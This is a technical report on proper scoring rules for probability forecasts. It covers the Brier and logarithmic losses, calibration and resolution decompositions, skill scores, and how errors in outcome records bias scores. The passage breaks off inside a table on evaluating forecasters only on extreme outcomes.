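# Proper scoring rules and their limits: what scores against verified outcomes show about competence and causal contribution

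## What a proper scoring rule is

A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast based on the outcome that followed. The rule is proper if a forecaster expects her best score when she reports the probability she believes. The idea comes from weather forecasting in the mid-twentieth century. Economists now use proper scoring rules to elicit people's beliefs, statisticians to fit models, and forecasting tournaments to rank entrants.

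Suppose a forecaster works for a city's road department. Every winter evening she states a probability that the temperature at the airport will fall below freezing overnight, and the department uses her figure to decide whether to send out the salt trucks. Over 400 nights, her average loss against the airport's readings is 0.06, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The city had few accidents on ice in that time. The score doesn't establish that she is a competent forecaster or that the roads are safe because of her, though people tend to infer both from a record like this, and both may be true. Competence is an ability she would carry to other winters and other questions, and her effect on the roads depends on what the department would have done with a different forecaster or with none.

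In this report, a forecast is a stated probability for an event, or a probability distribution over several possible outcomes. For a yes-or-no event, the outcome $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The literature has two sign conventions for scores. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats a score as a reward, so higher is better. Like most recent work, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) treats it as a penalty, so lower is better. This report uses the penalty convention.

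The definition of propriety compares two reports from the same person. Write $S(P,Q)$ for the penalty that someone who believes $Q$ expects if she reports $P$. The rule is proper if

$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q)$$

for every belief $Q$ and every report $P$: no lie has a lower expected penalty than the truth. The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P = Q$, so that every lie has a higher one. The gap between the two notions matters in practice. Take a rule that only checks whether the outcome the forecaster called more likely is the one that occurred. With a belief of 0.7 she expects to be wrong 30% of the time whether she reports 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99. Honesty is among her best policies, so the rule is proper, but she has no reason to prefer it.

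### The Brier loss

The best-known strictly proper rule squares the forecaster's error. If she reports $p$ and the outcome is $y$, her Brier loss is $(p-y)^2$. A report of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.09 if the night freezes and 0.49 if it does not. Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau invented the rule. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.

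The proof of propriety takes one line of algebra. Let $q$ be the forecaster's belief and $p$ her report. As she sees it, the night freezes with probability $q$, which costs her $(1-p)^2$, and stays mild with probability $1-q$, which costs her $p^2$. Her expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 \;=\; p^2 - 2pq + q \;=\; (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Only the term $(p-q)^2$ contains her report. It is zero when $p=q$ and positive otherwise, so only the honest report minimizes her expected loss. The other term, $q(1-q)$, is the loss she expects even when she is honest. It is largest, at 0.25, when she thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening, and it shrinks to zero as she approaches certainty.

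With $q = 0.7$, reporting 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21. Rounding up to 0.9 raises it to 0.25, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30. The added loss is the square of the distance between the report and $q$, so small misreports add little. A report of 0.75 adds only 0.0025. Strict propriety guarantees that reporting $q$ gives the lowest expected loss, but not that nearby reports do much worse.

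Squaring the distance is essential. Suppose the department instead scores her by the plain distance $|p-y|$. Her expected loss becomes $q(1-p) + (1-q)p$, which at $q=0.7$ equals $0.7 - 0.4p$ and so falls as $p$ rises. Reporting her true belief of 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.42, while reporting 1.0 gives 0.30. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) give the general result that expected absolute loss is lowest at a report of 1 when the belief exceeds one half, and at 0 when it is below one half. A forecaster who understands the rule will therefore report only 0 or 1, and the department will never learn whether she believed 55% or 95%.

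Gneiting and Raftery find the same fault in the linear score for continuous quantities, which they call improper "despite its intuitive appeal". This score equals the probability density that the forecaster placed on the value that occurred. A forecaster whose honest belief is a bell curve expects a higher score if she instead reports a narrow uniform distribution around its peak.

### The logarithmic loss and the general form

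The other standard rule is the logarithmic loss: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If she said 0.7 and the night froze, she loses $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$; if it stayed mild, she loses $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$. Her expected loss again splits into a part she cannot avoid and a part due to misreporting:

$$-q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p) \;=\; H(q) + D(q\,\|\,p).$$

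Here $H(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$ is the entropy of her belief, a measure of how uncertain she is. It is zero when she is certain and reaches $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when she thinks the chances are even. The other term,

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss she expects if she believes $q$ and reports $p$. It is zero only when the two agree. The Brier loss has the same structure, with $q(1-q)$ in the role of entropy and $(p-q)^2$ in the role of divergence.

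For a forecaster who believes 0.7, the expected losses under the three rules are:

| Report | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss | Absolute error (improper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The Brier and logarithmic columns both have their lowest value at the honest report, but they order the dishonest reports differently. Reports of 0.5 and 0.9 are equally bad under the Brier loss, while 0.9 is clearly worse under the logarithmic loss. A claim of certainty does worst under the logarithmic loss, because the loss is infinite if the claim turns out to be wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can also rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. They advise choosing the rule with the application in mind, since no rule avoids the problem.

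The rules disagree because they give different weights to the decisions a forecast might serve. The road department sends out its trucks when the probability of frost passes a threshold that depends on how bad a wasted trip is compared with an icy road. Gneiting and Raftery, building on work by Schervish, show that under mild conditions a proper rule for yes-or-no events is equivalent to a weighted sum of the losses from decisions at all such thresholds. The Brier loss weights every threshold $t$ equally. The logarithmic loss gives a threshold the weight $1/(t(1-t))$, which grows without limit near 0 and 1, so this loss suits users who care about the difference between a risk of one in a hundred and one in ten thousand.

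One theorem covers all of these rules. If higher scores are better, a rule for yes-or-no events is proper exactly when there is a convex function $G$ (one whose graph never bends downwards) such that a forecaster who reports $p$ earns $G(p) + (1-p)G'(p)$ if the event happens and $G(p) - pG'(p)$ if it does not. Her expected reward lies on the curve $G$ if she reports honestly, and on a tangent line, which never rises above the curve, if she misreports. The function $G(p) = p^2 - p$ gives the Brier loss with its sign reversed, and any other strictly convex curve gives another strictly proper rule.

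### Where the idea came from

Brier wanted a way to grade forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to game it. Meteorologists had argued about grading for more than half a century, and he observed that a forecaster under an arbitrary scheme may end up "hedging" or "playing the system". He wrote that it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to work out the weather.

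Brier illustrated the score with ten actual rain forecasts from a period in which it rained three times. They scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, where lower is better. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another would have done best by saying 0.3 every time, which would have scored 0.42. Saying 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44. Halved, these two constant-forecast scores are 0.21 and 0.22, which is what the formula $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$ gives when $q$ is the observed frequency of 0.3. The Weather Bureau tried the score on experimental six-hour rain forecasts, and some staff objected to it. Brier attributed part of the criticism to disillusionment at "finding so little ability to call for precipitation with much certainty".

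The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in 1952, and the computer scientist John McCarthy took up the general problem in 1956. Waghmare and Ziegel consider McCarthy the first to state propriety clearly, but Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea back at least to Good, and the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy.

McCarthy (1981) described his paper in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik. He had imagined an employer who pays a weatherman based on the weatherman's stated probabilities and the weather that follows, and asked which payments would lead the weatherman to state what he really thinks. McCarthy added that the mathematician Gleason found an error in the case of just two possible weathers, but that he himself had lost interest by then and never understood exactly what the error was.

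Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, used convex analysis to generalise McCarthy's characterisation. In the same year, Leonard Savage used proper rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, in which a probability is a person's degree of belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2007) extended the characterisation to forecasts of almost any kind of quantity.

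### What propriety guarantees

Under a proper scoring rule, reporting honestly gives a forecaster the best expected score, as calculated from her own beliefs. She may still score better on a single night by misreporting. If the road forecaster believes the probability of frost is 0.7 but reports 1.0, and frost occurs, her loss is 0, whereas an honest report would have given a loss of 0.09.

This guarantee assumes that the forecast does not change the event, because the algebra above keeps $q$ fixed whatever the value of $p$. It also assumes that the forecaster wants to minimise her expected loss. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, points out that this amounts to assuming that she is risk neutral, meaning that a sure dollar and an even chance of two dollars are worth the same to her. Suppose that the department pays her one dollar minus her Brier loss,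 and that her satisfaction grows with the square root of the money. If her belief is 0.7, she does best by reporting about 0.65, even though the rule is proper, because a report closer to one half narrows the gap between her two possible payments.

Where the conditions hold, the department learns what she believes but not whether her beliefs are accurate, because propriety is a property of the rule, not of the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.95 to events that each have a real chance of one half. She reports 0.95 and expects an average loss of about 0.05. Over many such events, her average loss will be about 0.45, compared with 0.25 if she had reported 0.5 each time. Her reports were still honest, and given her beliefs, no other report would have had a lower expected loss.

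Her bad result does show that scores also respond to accuracy. If $q$ is the real frequency of the event instead of the forecaster's belief, the same algebra shows that the average loss is lowest for the person whose report matches that frequency. *Proper Scoring Rules* treats the two readings in separate exercises. In one, Alice and Babur forecast the same long series of events, and Alice, who has the probability right, ends with the lower loss. In the other, Babur is tempted to announce something he does not believe, and expects a higher loss if he does. The comparison with Alice depends on their forecasting the same events under the same rule. One forecaster's average loss, taken alone, does not show how much of it comes from the forecaster's errors and how much from events that are hard to predict.

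A proper rule also doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to find out more. McCarthy treated this as a separate problem from honest reporting. His weatherman could run experiments at his own expense, and the employer wanted him to run the ones the employer would have chosen. McCarthy's solution was in effect to sell the weatherman the business, together with a fair side bet on the weather.

The Brier loss illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the road forecaster thinks the probability of frost is 0.5, she pays the department one dollar per unit of loss, and a perfectly reliable measurement would cost her a dollar. The measurement would save her an expected 25 cents, so she skips it and honestly reports 0.5. She would buy the measurement if the stakes were ten times higher, although the rule is strictly proper in both cases.

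Her record of 0.06 is therefore compatible with very different amounts of knowledge. She may have studied the pressure charts every evening in a city where frost is common and hard to predict. But if the city is mild and freezes on one night in sixteen, someone who knew only that frequency and reported it every evening would also have an average loss of about 0.06.

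## What an average score is made of

Forecasters with such different amounts of knowledge can have the same average loss because the average depends both on whether the department can take a forecaster's stated probabilities at face value and on whether those probabilities separate the nights that freeze from the nights that don't. Meteorologists worked out in the 1960s and 1970s how to measure each of these from the record of forecasts and outcomes.

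### Calibration and refinement

Put all the nights with the same forecast into one bin, so that every night on which the forecaster said 70% is together. Suppose bin $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ nights, the forecast on those nights was $p_k$, and a fraction $f_k$ of them froze. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, call the forecast the label of the bin. The calibration score is the average squared distance between labels and frequencies:

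$$K=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,(p_k-f_k)^2.$$

The refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes inside the bins:

$$R=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,f_k(1-f_k).$$

Lower is better for both. $K$ is zero when every label equals the frequency in its bin. $R$ is zero when every bin contains only frosty nights or only mild ones. The average Brier loss $B$ is their sum:

$$B = K + R.$$

The proof uses the same algebra that showed the Brier loss is proper, with the observed frequency $f_k$ in place of the belief $q$. The average loss in bin $k$ is therefore $(p_k-f_k)^2+f_k(1-f_k)$, and averaging over the bins gives the result.

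Relabeling the bins changes $K$ but not $R$. The refinement score is therefore the lowest Brier loss the forecaster could have had with the same bins, if she had labeled each one with the observed frequency of the event in it. Foster and Hart imagine a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. Someone who says 50% every day is calibrated, with a refinement score of 0.25. Someone who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days is miscalibrated, with $K = 0.0625$, but has separated the rainy days from the dry ones perfectly, so $R = 0$. Anyone who noticed the pattern could correct those forecasts by replacing 75% with 100% and 25% with 0%.

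Foster and Hart treat refinement as the mark of expertise. Suppose rain usually lasts exactly two days. A forecaster who has noticed this can put the days that follow exactly one day of rain into a separate bin, where it rains 90% of the time and the variance is only 0.09. Calibration doesn't show expertise, because a forecaster can guarantee it in the long run without knowing anything about the weather.

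### Equal scores, unequal information

In a town where half the nights freeze, two forecasters each divide the nights into two bins of equal size. It freezes on 80% of the nights in one of forecaster C's bins and on 20% in the other, but she labels them 60% and 40%. Each label is off by 0.2, so her calibration score is 0.04. Her refinement score is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, and her Brier loss is the sum of the two, 0.20. Forecaster E labels his bins about 72% and 28%, which match how often it freezes in each. His calibration score is 0 and his refinement score is $0.724 \times 0.276 = 0.20$, so his Brier loss is also 0.20.

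| Forecaster | Says | Frequencies in the bins | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60% / 40% | 80% / 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| E | 72% / 28% | 72% / 28% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

C knows more than E about which nights will freeze, but whether that helps the department depends on how it uses her forecasts. Suppose it keeps the trucks in when the probability of frost is below 35%. If it takes both forecasters' numbers at face value, it keeps the trucks in on the half of nights when E forecasts 28%. With C's forecasts it sends them out every night, because even her 40% is above the threshold, so E is more useful. Now suppose the threshold is 25%, and the department has kept C's record long enough to learn that frost occurs on only 20% of the nights when she forecasts 40%. It can then keep the trucks in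 on half the nights using C's forecasts, but on none using E's.

The forecaster in the last row of the table states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, every night. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish one night from another. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) contrasts calibration, which a base-rate forecast can satisfy perfectly, with strictly proper rules, which evaluate the whole forecast.

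A forecaster may also have information that her forecasts leave out. If C withheld her bins and announced 50% every night, her calibration error would fall from 0.04 to 0, but her Brier loss would rise from 0.20 to 0.25. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) distinguishes miscalibration from the loss that occurs when a summary discards some of the evidence. A calibration curve, which plots observed frequencies against stated probabilities, does not show the loss from discarded evidence.

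### Murphy's three terms

Allan Murphy published the version that most weather services use in 1973. It splits refinement into a part that depends only on the events and a part that depends on the forecaster. Let $f$ be the base rate over all the nights. Then

$$B=\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}\;-\;\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(f_k-f)^2}_{\text{resolution}}\;+\;\underbrace{f(1-f)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

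Reliability is the calibration score under another name, and a confusing one, since a high value means an unreliable forecaster. Resolution measures how far the frequencies in the bins spread out around the base rate, and here more is better. Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes, which is the loss from stating the base rate every night. The two forms agree because the variance within the bins equals the total variance minus the variance between them:

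$$R = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution}.$$

For C the terms are $0.04 - 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.20$, and for E they are $0 - 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.20$.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the terms without squaring any frequencies, as differences between the losses of three forecasts: the one issued, the same one with corrected labels, and the base rate. C's loss is 0.20 as issued and would be 0.16 with corrected labels, so her reliability term is 0.04. The base rate's loss is 0.25, so her resolution is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. Zhu and Ebert write in their notes on forecast verification that a statistical correction can always repair reliability in principle but can't add resolution.

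Bröcker (2009), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that the same three terms exist for every strictly proper rule and for events with any finite number of outcomes. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg had found a similar decomposition for yes-or-no events in 1982. Uncertainty becomes the entropy of the base rate, and the squared distances become the divergence that belongs to the rule. For the logarithmic loss,

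$$\text{average loss} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} D(f_k\,\|\,p_k) \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} D(f_k\,\|\,f) \;+\; H(f).$$

C's terms are $0.09 - 0.19 + 0.69 = 0.59$ and E's are $0 - 0.10 + 0.69 = 0.59$, so the two forecasters still have nearly equal scores after the change of rule.

When a record is short, the terms are less trustworthy than the total. If a forecaster never uses the same number twice, every bin holds a single night, every frequency is 0 or 1, and the formulas give any forecaster a refinement score of zero. Analysts therefore pool nearby forecasts, but small bins still make the refinement score look better than it should. Suppose someone attaches labels at random to tosses of a fair coin and uses each label five times. The refinement score will average 0.20 instead of the true 0.25, because the frequency of heads in each bin of five tosses varies by chance. *Estimating reliability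 and resolution of probability forecasts* reports that, in general, decomposing a finite record overstates how much recalibration could improve the score.

### Is calibration a standard of good forecasting?

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that calibration is a poor way to judge whether one set of probabilities is better than another, both in the long run and in the short run.

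Seidenfeld's long-run argument starts from a theorem that Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. A forecaster is coherent if her probabilities obey the axioms of probability. Dawid showed that a coherent forecaster who updates on what happens is almost certain that her own forecasts will turn out calibrated in the long run. This holds for each of two such forecasters even if they disagree about every event they forecast. Seidenfeld concluded that the demand for long-run calibration gives neither of them a reason to prefer the other's opinions.

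He argued that the calibration score is improper over a short run and encourages hedging. Suppose a forecaster believes that frost has a 90% chance tonight and a 10% chance tomorrow, independently, and that the department judges her by $K$ alone. If she reports 90% and 10%, each night has its own bin and her expected calibration score is 0.09. If she reports 50% both times, the two nights share a bin, and she gets a perfect score if exactly one of them freezes. That has an 82% chance of happening, so her expected $K$ falls to 0.045, even though her reports leave out what she knows about each night. Under the Brier loss, the same hedge would raise her expected penalty from 0.09 to 0.25.

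The short-run argument is right about the calibration score used by itself, and adding the refinement score fixes the problem. The long-run argument is weaker because it concerns what forecasters expect beforehand, while a department reading last winter's record already has the outcomes. If half of the nights to which a forecaster gave 95% turned out mild, she may call it bad luck. *The calibration question* accepts that even someone who regards probabilities as personal opinions can say this, but adds that she must weigh luck against the possibility that she knew too little.

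Calibration is also valuable even when it isn't a sign of knowledge. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, consider people who take a forecast at face value and choose the action that is best if it is correct. Their regret is how much better they would have done, on average, by choosing the best action for each bin in hindsight. Foster and Hart prove that forecasts are calibrated exactly when this regret vanishes for every such user with bounded stakes, whatever the decision. The road department with the 35% threshold would have had regret from trusting C and none from trusting E.

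Williams and Pettigrew use calibration more narrowly in *Accuracy and Calibration*. They borrow a case from Frank Ramsey in which a tray holds $m$ toadstools, $k$ of them wholesome, and someone who can't tell them apart must give each the same probability of being wholesome. Ramsey held that the best probability is $k/m$. Williams and Pettigrew require a measure of accuracy to rank $k/m$ best in this case, to vary continuously with each probability, and to add up over separate probabilities. The measures that meet these requirements are exactly the ones that strictly proper rules generate. The first requirement compares only assignments that give every toadstool the same probability, so someone who can tell them apart may still do better than $k/m$. Used this way, calibration supports proper scoring without giving anyone a reason to hide what they know.

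### Easy questions, hard questions and skill scores

The uncertainty term depends on the events, and it can affect the loss more than the forecaster's skill does. Someone who always says 5% about events with a base rate of 5% has a Brier loss of $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$. Someone who says 50% about tosses of coins she knows are fair has a loss of 0.25, and no forecaster without advance knowledge of the tosses could expect less. The first person's loss is much lower, even though he doesn't distinguish one event from another.

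The uncertainty term is only a rough guide to difficulty. The days in Foster and Hart's alternating climate have the same uncertainty as the coin tosses, 0.25, but anyone who sees the pattern can forecast them with no loss. The difficulty of a set of questions depends on how much a forecaster could learn about them from the available evidence, which the base rate does not show.

A common remedy is the skill score, which expresses a forecaster's improvement over some reference forecast as a share of the improvement that perfect foresight would have brought. For the Brier loss, perfect foresight scores 0 and the formula becomes

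$$\text{skill} = 1-\frac{B_{\text{forecaster}}}{B_{\text{reference}}}.$$

A higher skill score is better. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the reference, which is usually the base rate. C and E both have a skill score of 0.20. The road forecaster's average score of 0.06 would give her a skill score of 0.76 in a city where it freezes on half the nights, and about zero where it freezes on one night in sixteen.

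Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, criticises the use of skill scores, which the European weather centre and the UK Met Office both report as headline figures. His first objection is that skill scores compare forecasts with perfect foresight, which is usually impossible. The atmosphere is chaotic and instruments are noisy, so even a flawless model can only produce probabilities. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gets a skill score of zero, which looks like failure even though no better forecast was possible. A better denominator would use the score of the best possible probability forecast, but nobody knows that score.

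He also shows that the ratio is biased in finite samples. In one of his examples, two systems make point forecasts with the same average squared error. The expected skill of one relative to the other should be zero, but after $N$ forecasts it is $1 - N/(N-2)$, which is $-0.25$ when $N$ is 10. In simulations, he also found bias in the skill scores for the Brier and logarithmic losses. A test based on the ratio will therefore favor the reference system too often.

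Wheatcroft's remaining complaint is that the ratio loses the meaning of the difference in loss. With base-2 logarithms, the difference between two forecasters' average logarithmic losses is the number of bits of information one gained over the other. A one-bit advantage means that the better forecaster typically gave twice as much probability to what happened. Readers can't recover this difference from the skill score alone. Wheatcroft recommends reporting the difference itself, which is unbiased.

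The plain difference doesn't make unlike question sets comparable either. C improves on the base rate by 0.05, which nobody could do on events with a base rate of 5%, because forecasting that base rate every time gives a loss of only 0.0475. Both measures also depend on the choice of reference. Suppose half the questions concern a town that freezes on 5% of nights and half concern one that freezes on 95%. Someone who knows only the two towns' base rates, and forecasts the right one for each question, has a loss of 0.0475. Her skill score is 0.81 against the pooled base rate of 50% but zero against each town's own base rate.

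### Proper rules can disagree

Waghmare and Ziegel warn that proper rules can disagree, and two questions are enough to produce such a disagreement. Suppose forecaster X gives probability 0.60 to the actual outcome of each question, while forecaster Y gives it 0.99 on one and 0.43 on the other.

| | Probability given to the actual outcomes | Mean Brier loss | Mean logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
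| X | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.160 | 0.511 |
| Y | 0.99, 0.43 | 0.1625 | 0.427 |

X does slightly better on the Brier loss, and Y does clearly better on the logarithmic loss. Under the Brier loss, Y beats X by 0.160 on the question where she said 0.99 and trails by 0.165 on the other. Under the logarithmic loss, she beats X by 0.50 and trails by 0.33, because that loss rewards the step from 0.60 to 0.99 more heavily.

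In *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Du (2020) compares two forecasts of outcomes drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. One forecast is too wide, with standard deviation 2, and the other is too narrow, with standard deviation one half. The wide forecast has the lower expected logarithmic loss, 1.74 against 2.23, but the narrow one has the lower expected continuous ranked probability score, 0.61 against 0.66. This score, popular in meteorology, adds up the Brier losses for the events "the value is at most $z$" over every threshold $z$. Under a third strictly proper rule, the spherical score, the two forecasts tie.

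Du argues that every evaluation should include the logarithmic loss, because it depends only on the probability given to what happened. The continuous ranked probability score is better when the outcome falls near the middle of the forecast distribution, even if the forecaster put no probability there. A forecaster who predicts either a very cold night or a mild one, and nothing in between, gets her best score when the temperature falls in the gap. This is odd, but a department that cares how many degrees a forecast missed by still has a reason to use the score, since the logarithmic loss gives no credit for near misses.

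Proper scoring rules can rank two forecasters differently even when both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a specialist recognises a few conditions that let her forecast with certainty, and always correctly, on 19% of nights, half of them frosty. On the other nights she says 50%. She and E are both perfectly calibrated, but E has the lower Brier loss, 0.200 against 0.2025, and the specialist has the lower logarithmic loss, 0.56 against 0.59. Foster and Hart give a similar example with the Brier and spherical scores, and explain that refinement scores under different proper rules can rank forecasters differently. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, recommend comparing forecasts under several rules for this reason. An evaluator who does so should choose the rules before seeing the results,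 so that nobody can select a rule because it favours a particular forecaster.

### What a comparison of scores supports

When two forecasters answer the same questions, the uncertainty term is the same for both, so their average scores differ only because of calibration and resolution. A lower average loss therefore shows that one set of forecasts did better on those questions under that scoring rule.

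Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, compare two calibrated forecasters. Each reports the correct probability given what they know, and one knows everything the other knows and possibly more. Under every strictly proper rule, the better-informed forecaster's expected loss is at least as low as the other's, and the two losses are equal only if the extra information never changes the forecast.

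Suppose one forecaster sees the pressure chart and correctly says 70% on a certain kind of night. Her colleague sees the chart and the cloud cover, and can divide those nights into two equal groups with frequencies of 90% and 50%. On these nights the expected Brier loss falls from 0.21 to 0.17 and the expected logarithmic loss from 0.61 to 0.51. The entropy curve of a strictly proper rule bends downwards, so splitting a group into parts with different frequencies lowers the average loss.

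Bröcker gets the same ordering from sufficiency, which doesn't require one forecaster to have seen the other's evidence. One forecast is sufficient for another if adding random noise to the first can reproduce all the statistical properties of the second. C's forecasts are sufficient for E's because moving each night to the other bin with a probability of about 13% turns C's bins of 80% and 20% into E's bins of 72% and 28%. C therefore has the higher resolution under any strictly proper rule. But sufficiency guarantees a forecaster an expected total loss at least as low as the other's only if she is calibrated, and C is not. If she had forecast 59% and 41% for her two bins, her Brier loss would have been 0.204, which is worse than E's.

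Holzmann and Eulert also show that a standard statistical test on the difference in average loss will detect the benefit of extra information if the record is long enough and errors in estimating the probabilities become negligible. But a forecaster with a lower loss doesn't necessarily know more. E has a lower Brier loss than the specialist, but she recognises nights when frost is certain, and he can only give those nights a 72% chance of frost.

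## What an independently verified outcome adds

A loss compares a forecast with a record of what happened, and that record can be flawed in several ways. People who call an outcome verified may mean that the record is correct, that someone other than the forecaster made it, that the criteria for judging the outcome were set before the forecast, or that the forecaster could not have known the outcome when forecasting. Any of these conditions can hold without the others, and each rules out a different error.

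A correct record rules out mistakes about what happened, such as a faulty thermometer showing frost on a mild night, and an independent recorder rules out favouritism. Suppose the road forecaster keeps the record herself and forecasts a 70% chance of frost every night in a city where 70% of nights have frost. Her average Brier loss should be 0.21. If one night in ten is doubtful and she records all of those as frosty, about 3% of all nights will be mild nights recorded as frosty, and her loss will fall to 0.198.

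Settling the criteria in advance rules out reinterpretation. "Freezing" could refer to the air at the airport or the surface of the road, and a clerk who chooses between them the next morning can make many forecasts count as correct, even if he has no stake in the result. If the forecaster could not have known the outcome, her score cannot come from recalling it. Someone who looks out of the window at dawn before filing her probability isn't forecasting, even if the airport measures the temperature carefully.

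An outcome usually counts as verified if an outside recorder determines it using criteria fixed beforehand. This prevents favouritism and reinterpretation, but the recorder's verdict may still be wrong, and the forecaster may have known in advance what it would be.

### When verdicts are sometimes wrong

Suppose the recorder gets the verdict wrong with probability $e$, whatever the truth. The verdict is "yes" if the event happens and the record is right, or if the event doesn't happen and the record is wrong. A forecaster who believes the event has probability $p$ therefore gives a "yes" verdict the probability

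$$p(1-e)+(1-p)e \;=\; (1-2e)\,p+e.$$

Under a strictly proper rule, her best report is her forecast of the verdict, which is 0.86 when $p=0.9$ and $e=0.05$. This is closer to one half than her forecast of the event.

Such errors can reverse a ranking. If events happen 90% of the time, a forecaster who always says 90% has an expected Brier loss of 0.090 against the true outcomes, and one who always says 83% has an expected loss of 0.095. When 5% of the verdicts are wrong, the expected losses become 0.1220 and 0.1213, so the second forecaster scores better even though the first gives the correct probability. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) describes the general tendency of verification noise to favour more dispersed forecasts.

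When some verdicts are wrong, reporting a confident belief adds most to a forecaster's expected loss under the logarithmic rule. If 5% of verdicts are wrong, reporting a belief of 0.999 adds only 0.002 to her expected Brier loss but 0.15 to her expected logarithmic loss. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) considers a case where the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With an error rate of $e$, a forecaster who reports them exactly has an expected logarithmic loss of $\tfrac12+e$. She can reduce this by keeping her reports between $t$ and $1-t$, and the best $t$ is $2e/(1+2e)$. With 5% errors, $t$ is about 0.09 and her loss falls from 0.550 to 0.545. Reporting $(1-2e)p+e$, where $p$ is the true probability, would lower it further, to 0.543.

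Error rates of this size occur in practice. Paleka cites his earlier work, in which an AI search tool resolved questions with an error rate of 1–5%. The prediction market Polymarket has also repeatedly resolved questions mistakenly or controversially.

An evaluator who knows $e$ can apply the noise to the forecast too, scoring $(1-2e)p+e$ against the verdict when the forecaster reports $p$. This makes honest reporting the best strategy again. *Properization* (2018) recommends the equivalent for continuous quantities, where the forecaster predicts the true value and the evaluator adds the measurement noise before comparing the prediction with the observation. Scores from different recorders still aren't comparable. For an event with a 90% chance, an honest forecaster expects a loss of 0.12 when 5% of verdicts are wrong and 0.09 when none are.

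To compare such scores, the evaluator needs a rule whose expected value is the same as it would be without errors. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) develops rules that remove the bias in this way. If $S(p,z)$ is the loss against the verdict $z$, the corrected loss for errors that are equally likely in both directions is

$$\frac{(1-e)\,S(p,z)-e\,S(p,1-z)}{1-2e}.$$

With $e=0.05$, a report of 0.9 gets a corrected Brier loss of −0.034 after a "yes" verdict and 0.854 after a "no". If the event happened, 95% of verdicts are "yes", so the corrected loss averages 0.01, the same as the loss from an error-free record.

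These corrections depend on a good model of the errors. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) treats additive and multiplicative measurement errors as separate cases. With yes-or-no questions, the recorded outcome is more likely to be wrong when the wording is ambiguous or, for a question about freezing, when the temperature is close to zero. An evaluator who applies one average error rate will correct the clear cases too much and the doubtful ones too little.

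### Which outcomes people score

Even a perfect record misleads an evaluator who looks at only part of it. *Forecaster’s Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) describes how the public tends to judge forecasters after a disaster. Economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08 gained a reputation for superior foresight. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists won their appeal in 2015.

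If only disasters count, a forecaster does well by always predicting one. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A "perfect" forecaster knew part of what determined each outcome and gave the correct distribution for the rest. An "unconditional" forecaster gave the same overall bell curve every time. An "extremist" took the perfect forecast and shifted it upwards by 2.5. Lower is better in every column:

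| Forecaster | Logarithmic loss, all cases | Ranked probability score, all cases | Logarithmic loss, highest 5% of outcomes | Ranked probability score, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 0.46 | 2.30 | 0.96 |
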